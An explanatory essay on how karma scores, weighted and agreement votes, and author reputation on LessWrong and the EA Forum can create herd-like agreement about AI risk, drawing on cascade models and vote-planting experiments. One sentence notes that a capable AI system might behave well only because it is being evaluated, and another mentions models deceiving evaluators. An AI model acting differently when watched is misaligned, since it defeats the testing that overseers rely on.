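# How votes, reputation displays and visible names on discussion platforms shape agreement about AI risk

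## Where AI risk is debated, and how visible votes can create agreement

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause very large harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the debate about how likely this is and how to prevent it has taken place on a few websites where readers vote on what others write. Upvotes raise a post's public score and downvotes lower it. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the two main sites, call these points karma. Posts with more karma are easier to find, and users can see the total karma each author has earned.

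Voting of this kind helps readers find good writing among much that is bad. It may also produce agreement that isn't based on argument. A reader who sees forty votes for a claim, under a well-known name, has some reason to believe it before reading the argument. Each reader who then votes for it raises the count that later readers see.

### The forums, the conferences and the job market

The makers of LessWrong describe it as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making. The site first ran on a copy of Reddit's code. According to the 2021 essay *Improving on the Karma System*, the team that now runs LessWrong rebuilt it in 2017, changing much of the design but keeping karma. AI was an early interest on the site, largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many safety researchers credit his writings with bringing them into the field.

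The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Its *Welcome and FAQ* explains that the two sites share a database. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, though each site keeps its own karma. According to the guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members could post directly, drawn from OpenAI, DeepMind, a handful of institutes and funders, and their collaborators. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator wrote that the site mostly invites people instead of accepting applications, and that it sends newcomers to LessWrong, where votes are public.

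The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Anyone can post, comment or vote there without any karma, according to its user guide. The EA Forum and LessWrong both give more weight to votes from users with more karma, and let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment.

Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML are the established alternative, and they use appointed reviewers instead of reader votes. Many safety researchers avoid them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in the same article that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment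 as "very fringe". A warning about extinction could therefore have gone against the prevailing view at a conference while matching it on LessWrong, so pressure to conform could have worked in opposite directions in the two places.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) study how the AI safety community sustains itself. They identify four places where it both recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums together with career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. They open with an imagined student who joins a campus group, finds the forums, chooses a career in response and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading forum papers at night. Their critical study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* that the bibliography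 dblp lists as "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". They describe a route from forum to job but don't estimate how many people took it.

Other evidence for the route comes mostly from people inside the field. Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently vetted applicants to a new team, told Transformer that hiring somebody already known is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet. Funding is also concentrated. Transformer reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving has also funded the forums. The larger of two grants in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*, $2.59 million, went to LessWrong and exploratory new projects. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong,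 wrote in its fundraising appeal for 2026 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone had an interest in making this claim because it was asking for donations, though few people in the field would find the claim absurd.

None of this separates the effect of karma from the effect of being known in other ways, since people with high totals have usually also written a lot, gone to the same events and met the same grantmakers. Some research agendas have spread through forum posts, and forum writing has helped people get jobs and funding, but this doesn't show whether a thousand extra points would have changed any hiring or funding decisions.

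### Claims that nobody can check soon

On a site for programming questions, wrong answers are caught quickly because someone runs the code, sees the program crash and says so in a comment. Votes there can mislead, but readers can always quickly test an answer.

Tests often cannot settle claims about future AI. Navaie (2026) explains why in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. To claim that a system is safe is to claim that something will not happen, which no finite number of passed tests can establish. Nor can anyone test a civilisation until it fails, as engineers do with a beam. A capable system might also behave well because it is being evaluated, so passing a test is ambiguous evidence. The opposite claim, that a future system will cause a catastrophe, is just as hard to settle early because the system does not exist yet.

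When there is no decisive test, the usual substitute is for someone else to repeat the work, which seems rare. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten openly discussed their limitations, so the problem is hardly that authors hide their doubts.

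Researchers can already test some claims about AI risk, such as whether a current model deceives its evaluators, and forecasts about next year's models can be checked next year. But the most divisive claims, about whether much more capable systems will escape control and how likely disaster is, are the hardest to test. Readers who can't check a claim have to judge it by other things, such as how carefully it is argued, who wrote it, and what other readers thought of it. Usernames and karma scores show the last two at a glance.

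### How a cascade forms

Relying on other readers' judgment is often sensible, since they may know something you don't. Two papers from 1992 showed how a whole population can sensibly follow others' judgment and still end up wrong.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) begins with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51% chance that A is better. A hundred people each get a private, equally reliable hint about which is better, then choose one after another, seeing all the earlier choices. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's hint for B cancels out the hint they infer from the first choice, so they rely on the initial 51% and also pick A. They would have picked A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem as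 the second. All hundred eat at A, although the hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Each person behaved reasonably, but the harm arises because anyone who joins the crowd withholds a piece of evidence from everyone further back in the line. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. If the second diner had followed their private hint, the ninety-eight people behind them would have gone to B.

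In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often people go wrong when they can see earlier choices. Their model fits a voting site quite closely. Suppose a post makes a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and each reader forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Readers arrive one at a time, see the earlier votes, and vote up or down depending on whether the claim seems more likely to be true or false.

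Ana votes first. Her impression is favourable, so she votes up. Ben can infer her impression from her vote. If his own is also favourable, he votes up. If it is unfavourable, the two impressions cancel out, leaving him at 50%, so he flips a coin.

Suppose Ben votes up. Carla now sees two upvotes, and her own impression is unfavourable. She can compare how probable this situation is in each case:

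- If the claim is true, Ana's favourable impression had probability 0.7. Ben's upvote had probability 0.85 (0.7 for a favourable impression, plus half of the remaining 0.3 for the coin). Carla's unfavourable impression had probability 0.3. The product is 0.1785.
- If the claim is false, the same three events had probabilities 0.3, 0.65 and 0.7. The product is 0.1365.

The chance that the claim is true is 0.1785 divided by the sum of the two, or about 57%, so Carla should vote up despite her own impression. Dev, who comes next, knows that Carla would have voted up whatever she thought. He learns nothing from her vote, so he has only the earlier votes and his own impression to go on, as she did. The same is true of everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people follow those before them and their votes stop revealing their own evidence.

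If Ana and Ben had voted in opposite ways, their votes would have cancelled out and Carla would have been in the same position as Ana. That happens 21% of the time. When the claim is true, the first two votes start a run of upvotes 59.5% of the time and a run of downvotes 19.5% of the time. If neither run starts, the next two readers face the same odds, and so on until one does, so the crowd has a 24.7% chance overall of settling on the wrong answer. The chance that no run has begun after ten readers is only about 1 in 2,500.

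If Ben goes with his own impression whenever he is torn, instead of flipping a coin, his vote always reveals that impression. Carla is then 70% sure that the crowd is right, and the chance of a wrong run falls by more than a third, to 15.5%.

| How the readers decide | Chance that the outcome is right |
|---|---|
| One reader alone | 70% |
| A cascade of any length, with coin-flips when torn | 75.3% |
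| A majority of 3 who cannot see each other's votes | 78.4% |
| A cascade of any length, with one's own impression when torn | 84.5% |
| A majority of 11 who cannot see each other's votes | 92.2% |

A thousand votes in a coin-flip cascade provide less information than three votes cast by people who couldn't see how others voted. Banerjee concluded from a related result that people who don't yet know their place in line might all agree to prevent the first few from seeing what anyone else chose.

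Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that Carla does not need the history of votes, because the difference between upvotes and downvotes, which a simple karma score displays, gives her the same information. They also looked at what happens when a better-informed person votes first. If the first voter is right 71% of the time, the other readers are right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this, then Ben and everyone after him copy the first vote, and the crowd's accuracy stays at 71%. If the first voter is right only 69% of the time, Ben trusts his own judgment when they differ. His vote then gives later readers new information, and the crowd's accuracy rises to about 80%. Showing a respected person's vote first can therefore leave later readers worse off, even when the respect is deserved.

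In the model, cascades rest on the evidence of one or two people, however many have joined since, so a modest piece of public evidence can break them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if people's impressions are right 75% of the time and no outside evidence ever arrives, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. One public signal per thousand people raises that to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. Programmers get such a signal whenever somebody runs the code, but people who argue about systems that do not exist get few. This is the strongest reason to expect mistaken agreement to last longer among them than among programmers.

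The model differs greatly from a real comment thread. Its readers see only votes, while forum readers also see arguments, which can pass on the evidence that a bare vote conceals. If everyone could see everyone else's evidence, a long enough series of contrary impressions would change the crowd's view. Real voters can also abstain or explain their doubts at length, and in theory a wider range of choices weakens herding. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, responded to the criticism that herds vanish once investors can choose how much to invest. They argued that herds can still form if the model also lets investors choose when to invest. Three decades after the early herding models, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and two co-authors still concluded in the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that watching others can either pool information efficiently or block learning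 completely.

The problem is worse in practice than in the model, which treats readers' impressions as independent. People who have read the same introductory essays and talked to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes, and hiding the votes would not prevent this.

Agreement can also form without a cascade. People conform because they fear punishment, like to fit in, or have been given good reasons. Downvotes can work as punishment, and agreement that rests on punishment gets stronger as the crowd grows, while a cascade remains easy to overturn. *Improving on the Karma System* suggests that upvotes may attract upvotes on LessWrong, partly because people like to side with the powerful. Experiments with planted first votes can test whether voters there follow earlier votes.

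### Standing that brings more standing

Unlike a cascade, which concerns a single claim, the Matthew effect carries an advantage from one claim to the next through the person who makes them. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in 1968 after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. He was describing how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work.

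On a forum, a known author's post can outscore an equally good post by an unknown author even if no reader is biased. Suppose one in ten readers upvotes each post. The known author has followers who are notified of new posts, a feature the EA Forum offers, so 300 people read that post on the first day and 30 read the other. The scores are 30 and 3, although readers liked the posts equally. The EA Forum ranks posts higher if they are newer or have more karma, so the gap in readers widens on the second day. The known author's total karma grows, and on forums that weight votes by karma, that author's votes on other people's posts also count for more.

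An early reputation can be harmless or even useful if it came from good work, because it draws attention to someone likely to do more of it. It does harm when it came from luck or from saying what the first readers already believed, because readers can't tell the difference from the later totals.

### Score, belief and truth

Votes can change what people see, what they say and what they believe, and these need separate evidence.

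Karma most directly affects what people see, because the sites use it for ranking. High scores move a post up, and LessWrong's software has collapsed comments with low ones. But the score is only a rough guide to approval. *Improving on the Karma System* criticizes the fact that fifty upvotes and fifty downvotes of equal weight leave the same score as no votes at all. A reader who skims fifty posts in an evening also casts many more votes than one who thinks hard about two.

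How votes affect what people say is harder to observe, because nobody can count the comments that users decided not to write. The essayist admitted to feeling a pull, when writing in public, towards shorter, snappier and somewhat less accurate text that skimmers would finish. A critic who expects downvotes may soften an objection, post it elsewhere or leave, which makes the thread look more unanimous than its readers are.

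A score can be very different from voters' private beliefs. In Carla's thread, the claim could be false and still get a thousand upvotes in a row once a run has started. About 700 of those voters would have an unfavourable impression of the claim and be only 57% sure it was true, while the other 300 would be about 88% sure. Their average confidence would be around 66%, but the score would be roughly +1,000. A newcomer who took the votes for a thousand independent opinions would be almost certain that the false claim was true.

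The field itself shows some sign of such a gap. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which they were asked to answer from their own picture of the world without deferring to other people's opinions. Their answers were more divided than an outsider might have guessed. The experts were not a random sample, and the interviews did not compare anyone's answers with votes on a forum. Still, the results suggest that asking people one at a time, and telling them not to defer, can bring out disagreement that is hard to see in the public conversation.

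Even an accurate survey of beliefs would not establish whether those beliefs are true. Lightcone Infrastructure defends LessWrong's record by pointing to subjects that its users took seriously before most people did, including deep learning and the COVID pandemic, though it concedes that this is an imperfect measure of good judgement. The record counts in the site's favour because it shows that users noticed important subjects early, but it does not show whether they are right about how those subjects will turn out.

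## LessWrong and the EA Forum: weighted votes and a separate vote for agreement

A vote on LessWrong or the EA Forum is worth anything from 1 to 16 points, depending on the voter's karma and on how the voter clicks. One click casts a normal vote. Holding the button down, or tapping twice on a phone, casts a strong vote. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength* (2024), a normal vote counts for 1 point until the voter has 1,000 karma and for 2 points from then on. Strong votes rise much further:

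| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 100 | 3 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 250 | 4 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 500 | 5 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 175,000 | 14 |
| | | 250,000 | 15 |
| | | 500,000 | 16 |

The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same numbers because the two sites share software. Each extra point takes very roughly twice as much karma as the one before. The steps between 50,000 and 100,000 break that pattern, and the developer who chose them later couldn't remember why. Few users get near the top of the table. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, which covers LessWrong's yearly vote on older posts, reports that users reach about 6 points fairly quickly, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have as many as 14.

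### How two voters can outweigh ten

Suppose ten newcomers each give a comment a normal upvote, worth 1 point, and two veterans, each with 5,000 karma, give it strong downvotes worth 8 points apiece. Excluding the author's automatic upvote, the comment's score is 10 − 16 = −6, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents five to one.

The veterans' karma is only part of the reason. With the same twelve people holding the same opinions, the score would have been +6 if the veterans had cast normal votes. It would have been +4 if both groups had voted strongly and each newcomer had at least 10 karma.

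One EA Forum user argued in 2025 that the freedom to strong-vote at will is more worrying than the vote weights, because people can give themselves more power by strong-voting more often. Someone with modest karma who strong-votes constantly may move more scores than a veteran who rarely does. Several LessWrong veterans said they had become more sparing as their strong votes grew, since 10 points would outweigh the other votes on most comments. Another user pointed out that this restraint is fragile, because anyone who suspects others of strong-voting freely has a reason to do the same.

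To rank posts on its front page, LessWrong uses the type of formula that the technology site Hacker News uses, which divides a post's points by a power of its age. In simplified form:

rank = karma ÷ (hours since posting + 2)^g

The exponent g sets how fast posts sink. If g were 1, a two-day-old post with 100 karma would rank level with an eight-hour-old post with 20. Early votes matter a great deal under any formula of this kind. Also with g at 1, 8 points would raise a two-hour-old post as much as 100 points would raise a two-day-old one. Some of those early points come from the author, because the software strong-upvotes users' own posts by default. One EA Forum user described a co-authored post that started with 8 or 9 points from its two authors, which put it well above other posts published at the same time.

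Staff can override the ranking. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week to put at the top of the front page and send to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. The EA Forum's staff also promote posts, including some they think readers overlooked because of a dull title or unlucky timing. They move posts about the effective altruism community itself down the front page, and readers can adjust how much they see of any topic.

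Comments with low enough scores collapse, and readers must click to see the text. The cut-off has varied. An older version of LessWrong left replies to comments at −3 or below out of its lists of recent and top comments, and an EA Forum user who worked through some examples in 2025 recalled that −6 was low enough to hide a comment there. If that is right, the comment that ten of twelve voters liked would be hidden, and later readers who might have upvoted it would first have to open it. The user compared this to cloture, the procedure by which a parliament ends a debate, and noted that parliaments usually require a supermajority for it.

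### The case for unequal votes

When the developers introduced strong votes in 2018, they wanted the score to reward what thoughtful people found good after consideration, rather than count how many people reacted. They explained that rewarding posts for drawing many reactions tends to produce clickbait, tribal writing and inoffensive writing.

They also wanted scores to stay stable when outsiders arrive. A post that reaches Reddit's front page collects votes from huge numbers of people who don't normally read its section, so the highest-scoring posts in a section often have little to do with its subject. On LessWrong, thirteen regulars with 8-point votes can cancel out a hundred new accounts. Weighted votes also make fake accounts less useful, which supporters on the EA Forum count as another advantage.

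But the software can't distinguish outsiders who lower the standard from outsiders who know more than the regulars. A machine-learning professor who opens an account to object to an argument about AI risk gets a 1-point vote, the same as a troll. One EA Forum user thought it absurd that their vote counted about three and a half times as much as that of a distinguished academic who was too busy to write there. The user compared the system to long job interviews, which favour people with time to spare.

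### "Must be destroyed"

The best-known attack on the system is Czynski's *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed", 2021). Czynski argued that people judge claims partly by the status of whoever makes them, usually without noticing. Well-known users already influence readers through what they write, and in Czynski's view, giving their votes more weight extends that influence to everything they vote on.

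Readers could hide the scores, but Czynski thought this would achieve little because each reader would still assume that everyone else could see them. The essay illustrates this with a party game in which players score points for writing the same words as others. A sensible player asked to list insects writes "spider", despite knowing that a spider isn't an insect and that the other players probably know this too. Similarly, a forum could treat a claim as settled because each member expects the others to. Czynski's proposed remedies ranged from sorting posts by unweighted votes to abolishing votes on comments.

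A member of the LessWrong team replied that weighting was a bet on the site's culture being healthy, and that the bet was going fairly well. New writers, including Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Daniel Kokotajlo, kept arriving, earning reputations and changing the site. All three became known for work on AI risk, so their examples show that newcomers could rise, but not that someone who rejected the site's main concerns could.

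One reader asked Czynski for a few excellent posts by little-known users that had strangely low scores, and nobody in the thread supplied any. Another pointed out that even if the site's writing was as poor as Czynski said, weighting might still be keeping worse material out. This reader thought the system could be worth having despite any harm from social proof, if users with high karma judged better than the rest. A user who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong partly agreed with Czynski. They said they were embarrassed not to have foreseen the problem, but weren't sure that it outweighed the benefits. If they were starting a new forum, they would experiment with having no votes.

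### Does the system feed itself?

In April 2025 an EA Forum user opened a poll on whether vote power should scale with karma. The user worried that people with popular views get more karma and therefore stronger votes, which they then use to give more karma to people who share their views.

One respondent described the loop with two factions, one of 67 people and one of 33, who upvote only their own side. If everyone writes equally often, the majority's comments at first score about twice as much as the minority's. If vote weight rose in proportion to karma, each majority member's vote would soon count twice as much as a minority member's, and the majority's lead in scores would grow to four to one, then eight to one, and so on without limit.

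Under the real table, the loop still exists between two established camps but is much weaker. Once the majority have 5,000 karma each and the minority 2,500, their strong votes are worth 8 and 7 points. The majority's comments then get 67 × 8 = 536 points and the minority's get 33 × 7 = 231, a lead of 2.3 to one, and further rounds hardly increase it.

If the 33 are new, however, their votes are worth 1 point each, and their comments get 33 points against 536, a ratio of 16 to one. The system greatly harms a minority that has just arrived but does little harm to one that has been on the site for years. This matters for AI risk because many of the people best placed to challenge the forums' views work in universities or companies and have never posted there.

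Supporters in the poll said they rarely saw this go wrong. One agreed with most of the negative scores they saw and credited weighting with keeping moderation manageable. A critic answered that volunteers moderate Reddit's section on Microsoft Excel, which is about three times as active, without weighted votes. Another user replied that Excel is unlikely to produce a collapse like that of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. Supporters also pointed out that users with high karma disagree with each other. The account with the second-highest karma belonged to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is one of the fiercest critics of the movement's largest funder.

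One critic said that a couple of heavily weighted downvotes could sink a reasonable comment in a discussion of animal welfare. Another said that after they argued against claims of genetic differences in intelligence between races, their older, unrelated writing lost points, which also weakened their own votes. The forum forbids mass downvoting of one person, and its administrators can look up votes if they suspect it, but a few spiteful votes would go unnoticed. The same critic warned that a poll of current users was bound to overstate support for the system, because people who disliked it had already left or stopped posting much. Many respondents wanted to keep the weighting but reduce it.

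Nobody in either debate could compare a weighted forum with an otherwise identical unweighted one. The closest evidence comes from LessWrong's second annual Review. The organisers compared the results among users with at least 1,000 karma with those among other groups of voters, and found no major differences in the top ten or so posts or the top forty to fifty. Veterans and newer users apparently agree quite well about which posts are best when hundreds of people vote. This is much weaker evidence that they would agree about a disputed comment with, say, twelve votes.

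### Separating "worth reading" from "true"

Karma votes are supposed to show whether a reader wants to see more of something. The EA Forum's guidelines discourage readers from using strong downvotes to mean "I disagree with this opinion." Because votes are private, the guideline depends on voters choosing to follow it.

In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote to every new comment, for whether readers agree with it, and the EA Forum did the same two months later. These agreement votes do not affect the author's karma, the order of comments or which comments the site hides. A careful comment arguing that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction might now show +30 for karma and −25 for agreement if most readers find it useful but wrong. With only one vote, some of those readers would have upvoted the comment for its care and others would have downvoted it for its conclusion, and neither reaction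 would have been clear from the total.

Some users objected to the change. One LessWrong user had wanted a vote on whether a comment was true or false, and feared that "agree" would mostly measure how much the commenter resembled the crowd. The same user found negative agreement scores so disheartening that they felt like leaving, which ordinary downvotes had never made them feel. Others worried that people who could click "disagree" would stop writing out their objections. Some readers thought agreement should affect how comments are ranked, since someone who asks a factual question wants to see the right answer first.

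The totals are also hard to interpret. LessWrong weights agreement votes like karma votes, and soon after the launch a user saw a single voter take a comment's agreement score to −10. A comment at +8 for karma and −9 for agreement might have had seventeen voters or two. In July 2023 the EA Forum dealt with part of this problem by abolishing strong agreement votes, as *Forum feature update* announced.

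The sites also differ on whether agreement votes make sense for whole posts. The EA Forum's developers started with comments, largely because that was technically easier, and users then persuaded them to extend the votes to posts. A commenter on *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions* argued that many posts present a few arguments and then a conclusion, so rejecting the conclusion amounts to disagreeing with the post. The EA Forum made the change in October 2023, according to *Forum update* (2023).

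LessWrong has not added agreement votes to posts. One of its developers argued that an agreement vote treats everything in a text as a single statement that is either true or false. The developer thought this usually works for a short comment but almost never for a post. A user replied that readers already reduce long posts to simple approval or disapproval, and that without an agreement button they express it through karma, which pushes minority views below zero and may drive away the people who write them. The developer was not very confident of being right. Since the main arguments about AI risk appear as posts, LessWrong lacks the second vote where it would arguably be most useful.

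### Do the two votes separate in practice?

Giving agreement its own vote appears to have only partly separated it from overall karma. In *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an EA Forum user plotted the two scores for comments from 2022 and found a strong relationship, though the post gives no coefficient. The user had started looking for exceptions after seeing a heavily downvoted comment that readers strongly agreed with, and found several kinds. A commenter noticed that the comments with the most agreement were all defences against questions or criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders or their decisions.

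A comment's overall and agreement scores may rise together because readers overrate comments they agree with, which is the bias the agreement vote was meant to reduce. But the scores could also rise together when everyone votes as the designers intended, if readers are good judges and true comments tend to be both more useful and more convincing.

Another commenter suspected that the two scores move together mainly because some comments have more readers than others. If 10% of readers upvote every comment and 6% vote that they agree with it, a comment with 1,000 readers gets 100 upvotes and 60 agreement votes, and one with 50 readers gets 5 and 3. The scores then move together perfectly even though nobody has confused the two questions. Measuring how often people do confuse them would require comparing individual voters' choices on the same comment, but votes are private.

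### What karma measures

In the discussion of *Forum karma overrates some posts*, a member of the EA Forum's team, writing in a personal capacity, said karma was mainly for ordering the front page and indicating what to read. The staff member didn't mind if a post a thousand times as useful as another didn't get a thousand times as much karma.

Karma favours subjects that everyone can have an opinion on. Suppose 1,000 people feel able to judge a post about the site's font and 100 of them upvote it, while only 50 can follow a technical post and 40 of them upvote it. The font post scores higher, by 100 to 40, although only 10% of its qualified readers liked it, compared with 80% for the technical post. One user in the discussion concluded that a high score was good evidence of quality but a low score was weak evidence against it. Another admitted to wanting to read technical posts but ending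 up with community news because it took less effort.

*Karma Police*, an EA Forum post from September 2022, tried to measure how well karma picks out valuable posts. Its benchmark was the Decade Review, in which users scored posts from −9 to +9 according to how valuable they had turned out to be. *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review* explains that the Review covered everything published before 2021. *Karma Police* took the top 150 posts from the Review and the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings.

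That correlation is less reliable than it looks, because more than half of the Review's 150 posts were missing from the karma list and the author gave each of them an arbitrary rank of 1,000. A different rank would have changed the correlation. The Review is also a flawed benchmark, since voters could only reward posts they had read and karma had influenced what they read. The two rankings would therefore partly agree even if both were poor. The author called the result a passing grade that needed more investigation, and noted that some of the movement's most influential books did not appear in the Review.

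LessWrong's first Review had a similar result. Among roughly 74 posts from 2018, the correlation between karma and the later Review votes was 0.36. It was 0.43 without one post, which voters had marked down because of its author, according to the user who did the calculation. Karma tracked the Review votes quite well up to about 150 points and poorly above that. One reader saw this as weak evidence of a cascade among the most popular posts. A developer suggested that the software could instead have inflated the highest scores, because it made everyone vote at full strength until June 2018.

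Comparing the karma of the same post on both sites avoids some of these problems, because the text is identical. In 2025 a user did this for 189 posts that their authors had published on both forums, sorted them by topic, and estimated how much LessWrong karma corresponded to 100 karma on the EA Forum.

| Topic | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
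| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 81 |
| Maximization | 24 | 43 |
| Other cause areas | 11 | 35 |

The sites differ in size, so the useful comparison is between rows. Relative to the EA Forum, hypothetical posts about AI safety did over four times as well on LessWrong as posts about other causes, and nearly twice as well as factual posts about AI safety. A post's score therefore depends heavily on what its audience likes to read about, as well as on its quality. The details are less certain because one person chose the categories and assigned the posts to them, some groups are small, and authors don't cross-post at random. The model explained 59% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but it assumed that a post with no karma on one site would have none on the other, which tends to inflate that percentage.

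### A second judgement, a year later

LessWrong tries to correct for karma with its annual Review. The announcement of *The LessWrong 2022 Review* invited users to step back from fads and "the sweet taste of karma" and ask which posts had really helped them think. The Review has three phases. A post needs two preliminary votes to enter a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final vote.

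In the final vote, stronger votes use disproportionately more points. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. Each extra unit of strength takes one more point than the unit before it, so a vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 points. Giving one post the maximum vote therefore takes as many points as 45 votes of strength 1 on other posts. Strong karma votes don't use up points in this way.

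This judgement is more careful than the first because of the delay and the written reviews, but it is not independent. Initially only users with 1,000 karma could vote in the Review. Later everyone could, but votes from users above that threshold counted three times as much. The organisers came to dislike the sudden jump, and since the 2023 Review they have multiplied each person's votes by the strength of that person's strong vote, though they concede that karma is a "pretty messy indicator" of judgement. A long-standing user's ballot therefore counts eight or nine times as much as a complete newcomer's. The first Review hid authors' names during voting, and later ones have mostly shown them.

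The Review also covers only a small share of posts. Users published 4,826 in 2024. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 671 of them received nominations, 196 (about 4%) reached the final list and 363 people voted. A post that got little attention on its first day gets a second look only if somebody remembers it a year later. Joe Carlsmith wrote the winning post and five others in the top fifty.

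Criticism of popular ideas can do well. In the 2023 results, a post attacking almost every argument for interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside AI models, came 26th out of more than 200. Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development came sixth, while a detailed rebuttal of his reasons for expecting catastrophe came 87th, outside the fifty that the site displays. Voters may have found the rebuttal less valuable, or may have liked it less because most of them already disagreed with it.

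## Planting a first rating: experiments on a news site and on LessWrong

A forum post with 200 karma may be excellent, or its first few readers may have happened to like it and later readers followed them. We can't tell which by watching the forum, because each post has only one voting history. Experimenters can instead repeat the voting from the start several times and compare the results, or plant a random first rating and measure how long its effect lasts.

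### Eight copies of the same music chart

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe an experiment, now known as the Music Lab, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their music website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads. These visitors also saw how many earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

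The choices of people who saw no counts measured each song's appeal. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among those people, with bigger hits and bigger flops. The worlds also produced different hits. For each song, the researchers took the gap between its shares of downloads in two worlds (4 points if it got 5% in one and 1% in the other) and averaged such gaps over every pair of worlds. The gaps were larger than those between random halves of the people who saw no counts. The songs and the kinds of people were the same everywhere, so the extra difference came from chance events early on. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

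Someone who visited only one world would have seen broad agreement about which songs were good, with no reason to suspect that listeners in another world agreed on different ones.

When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, success became still more unequal and harder to predict. Most forums resemble this ranked list. But ranking also gave popular songs a better place on the page, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the download counts themselves. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, later found that social influence need not make success unpredictable, and that much depends on how a site orders its items.

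Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then ran a new experiment with 12,207 people and inverted the chart for some of them, using false download counts to make the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best ones recovered in the long run. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, expects this kind of recovery when enough people resist the crowd and choose what is best. Suppose an inferior song leads a better one by 50 downloads. If 40 of every 100 newcomers take whichever song is ahead and 60 take the better one, the lead shrinks by 20 per 100 newcomers and disappears after 250. If 60 follow the crowd and 40 don't, the lead keeps growing. Listeners can find out which of two songs they prefer by playing both, but reading two arguments about future AI doesn't settle which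 is right, so fewer readers may be able to correct a misleading rating.

The download counts seem to have influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) describe this reanalysis of the Music Lab in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*. They use it to explain why a later laboratory study found no social influence, since that study had only ten songs and participants could listen to them all. Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab in 2020 with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals and again found that visible votes made success more unequal and less predictable. But people take in a picture at a glance, so this experiment covers only how people choose what to pay attention to.

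Nobody can read everything on a forum, so scores would affect which arguments get read even if everyone judged what they read independently. If this were the only effect, an extra vote would make no difference to a comment that readers were going to see anyway.

### One random vote on 101,281 comments

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) on a news site similar to Reddit. They couldn't name the site for legal reasons. Over five months, as each of 101,281 comments appeared, they either gave it one random vote or left it alone. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an upvote and 1,942 got a downvote, roughly the ratio in which the site's users voted up and down. The other 95,000 or so were the comparison group.

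The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 people would normally have upvoted, 66 would now do so. These comments' final scores were also 25% higher on average than those of comments with no planted vote. The comments were chosen at random, so better writing can't explain the difference.

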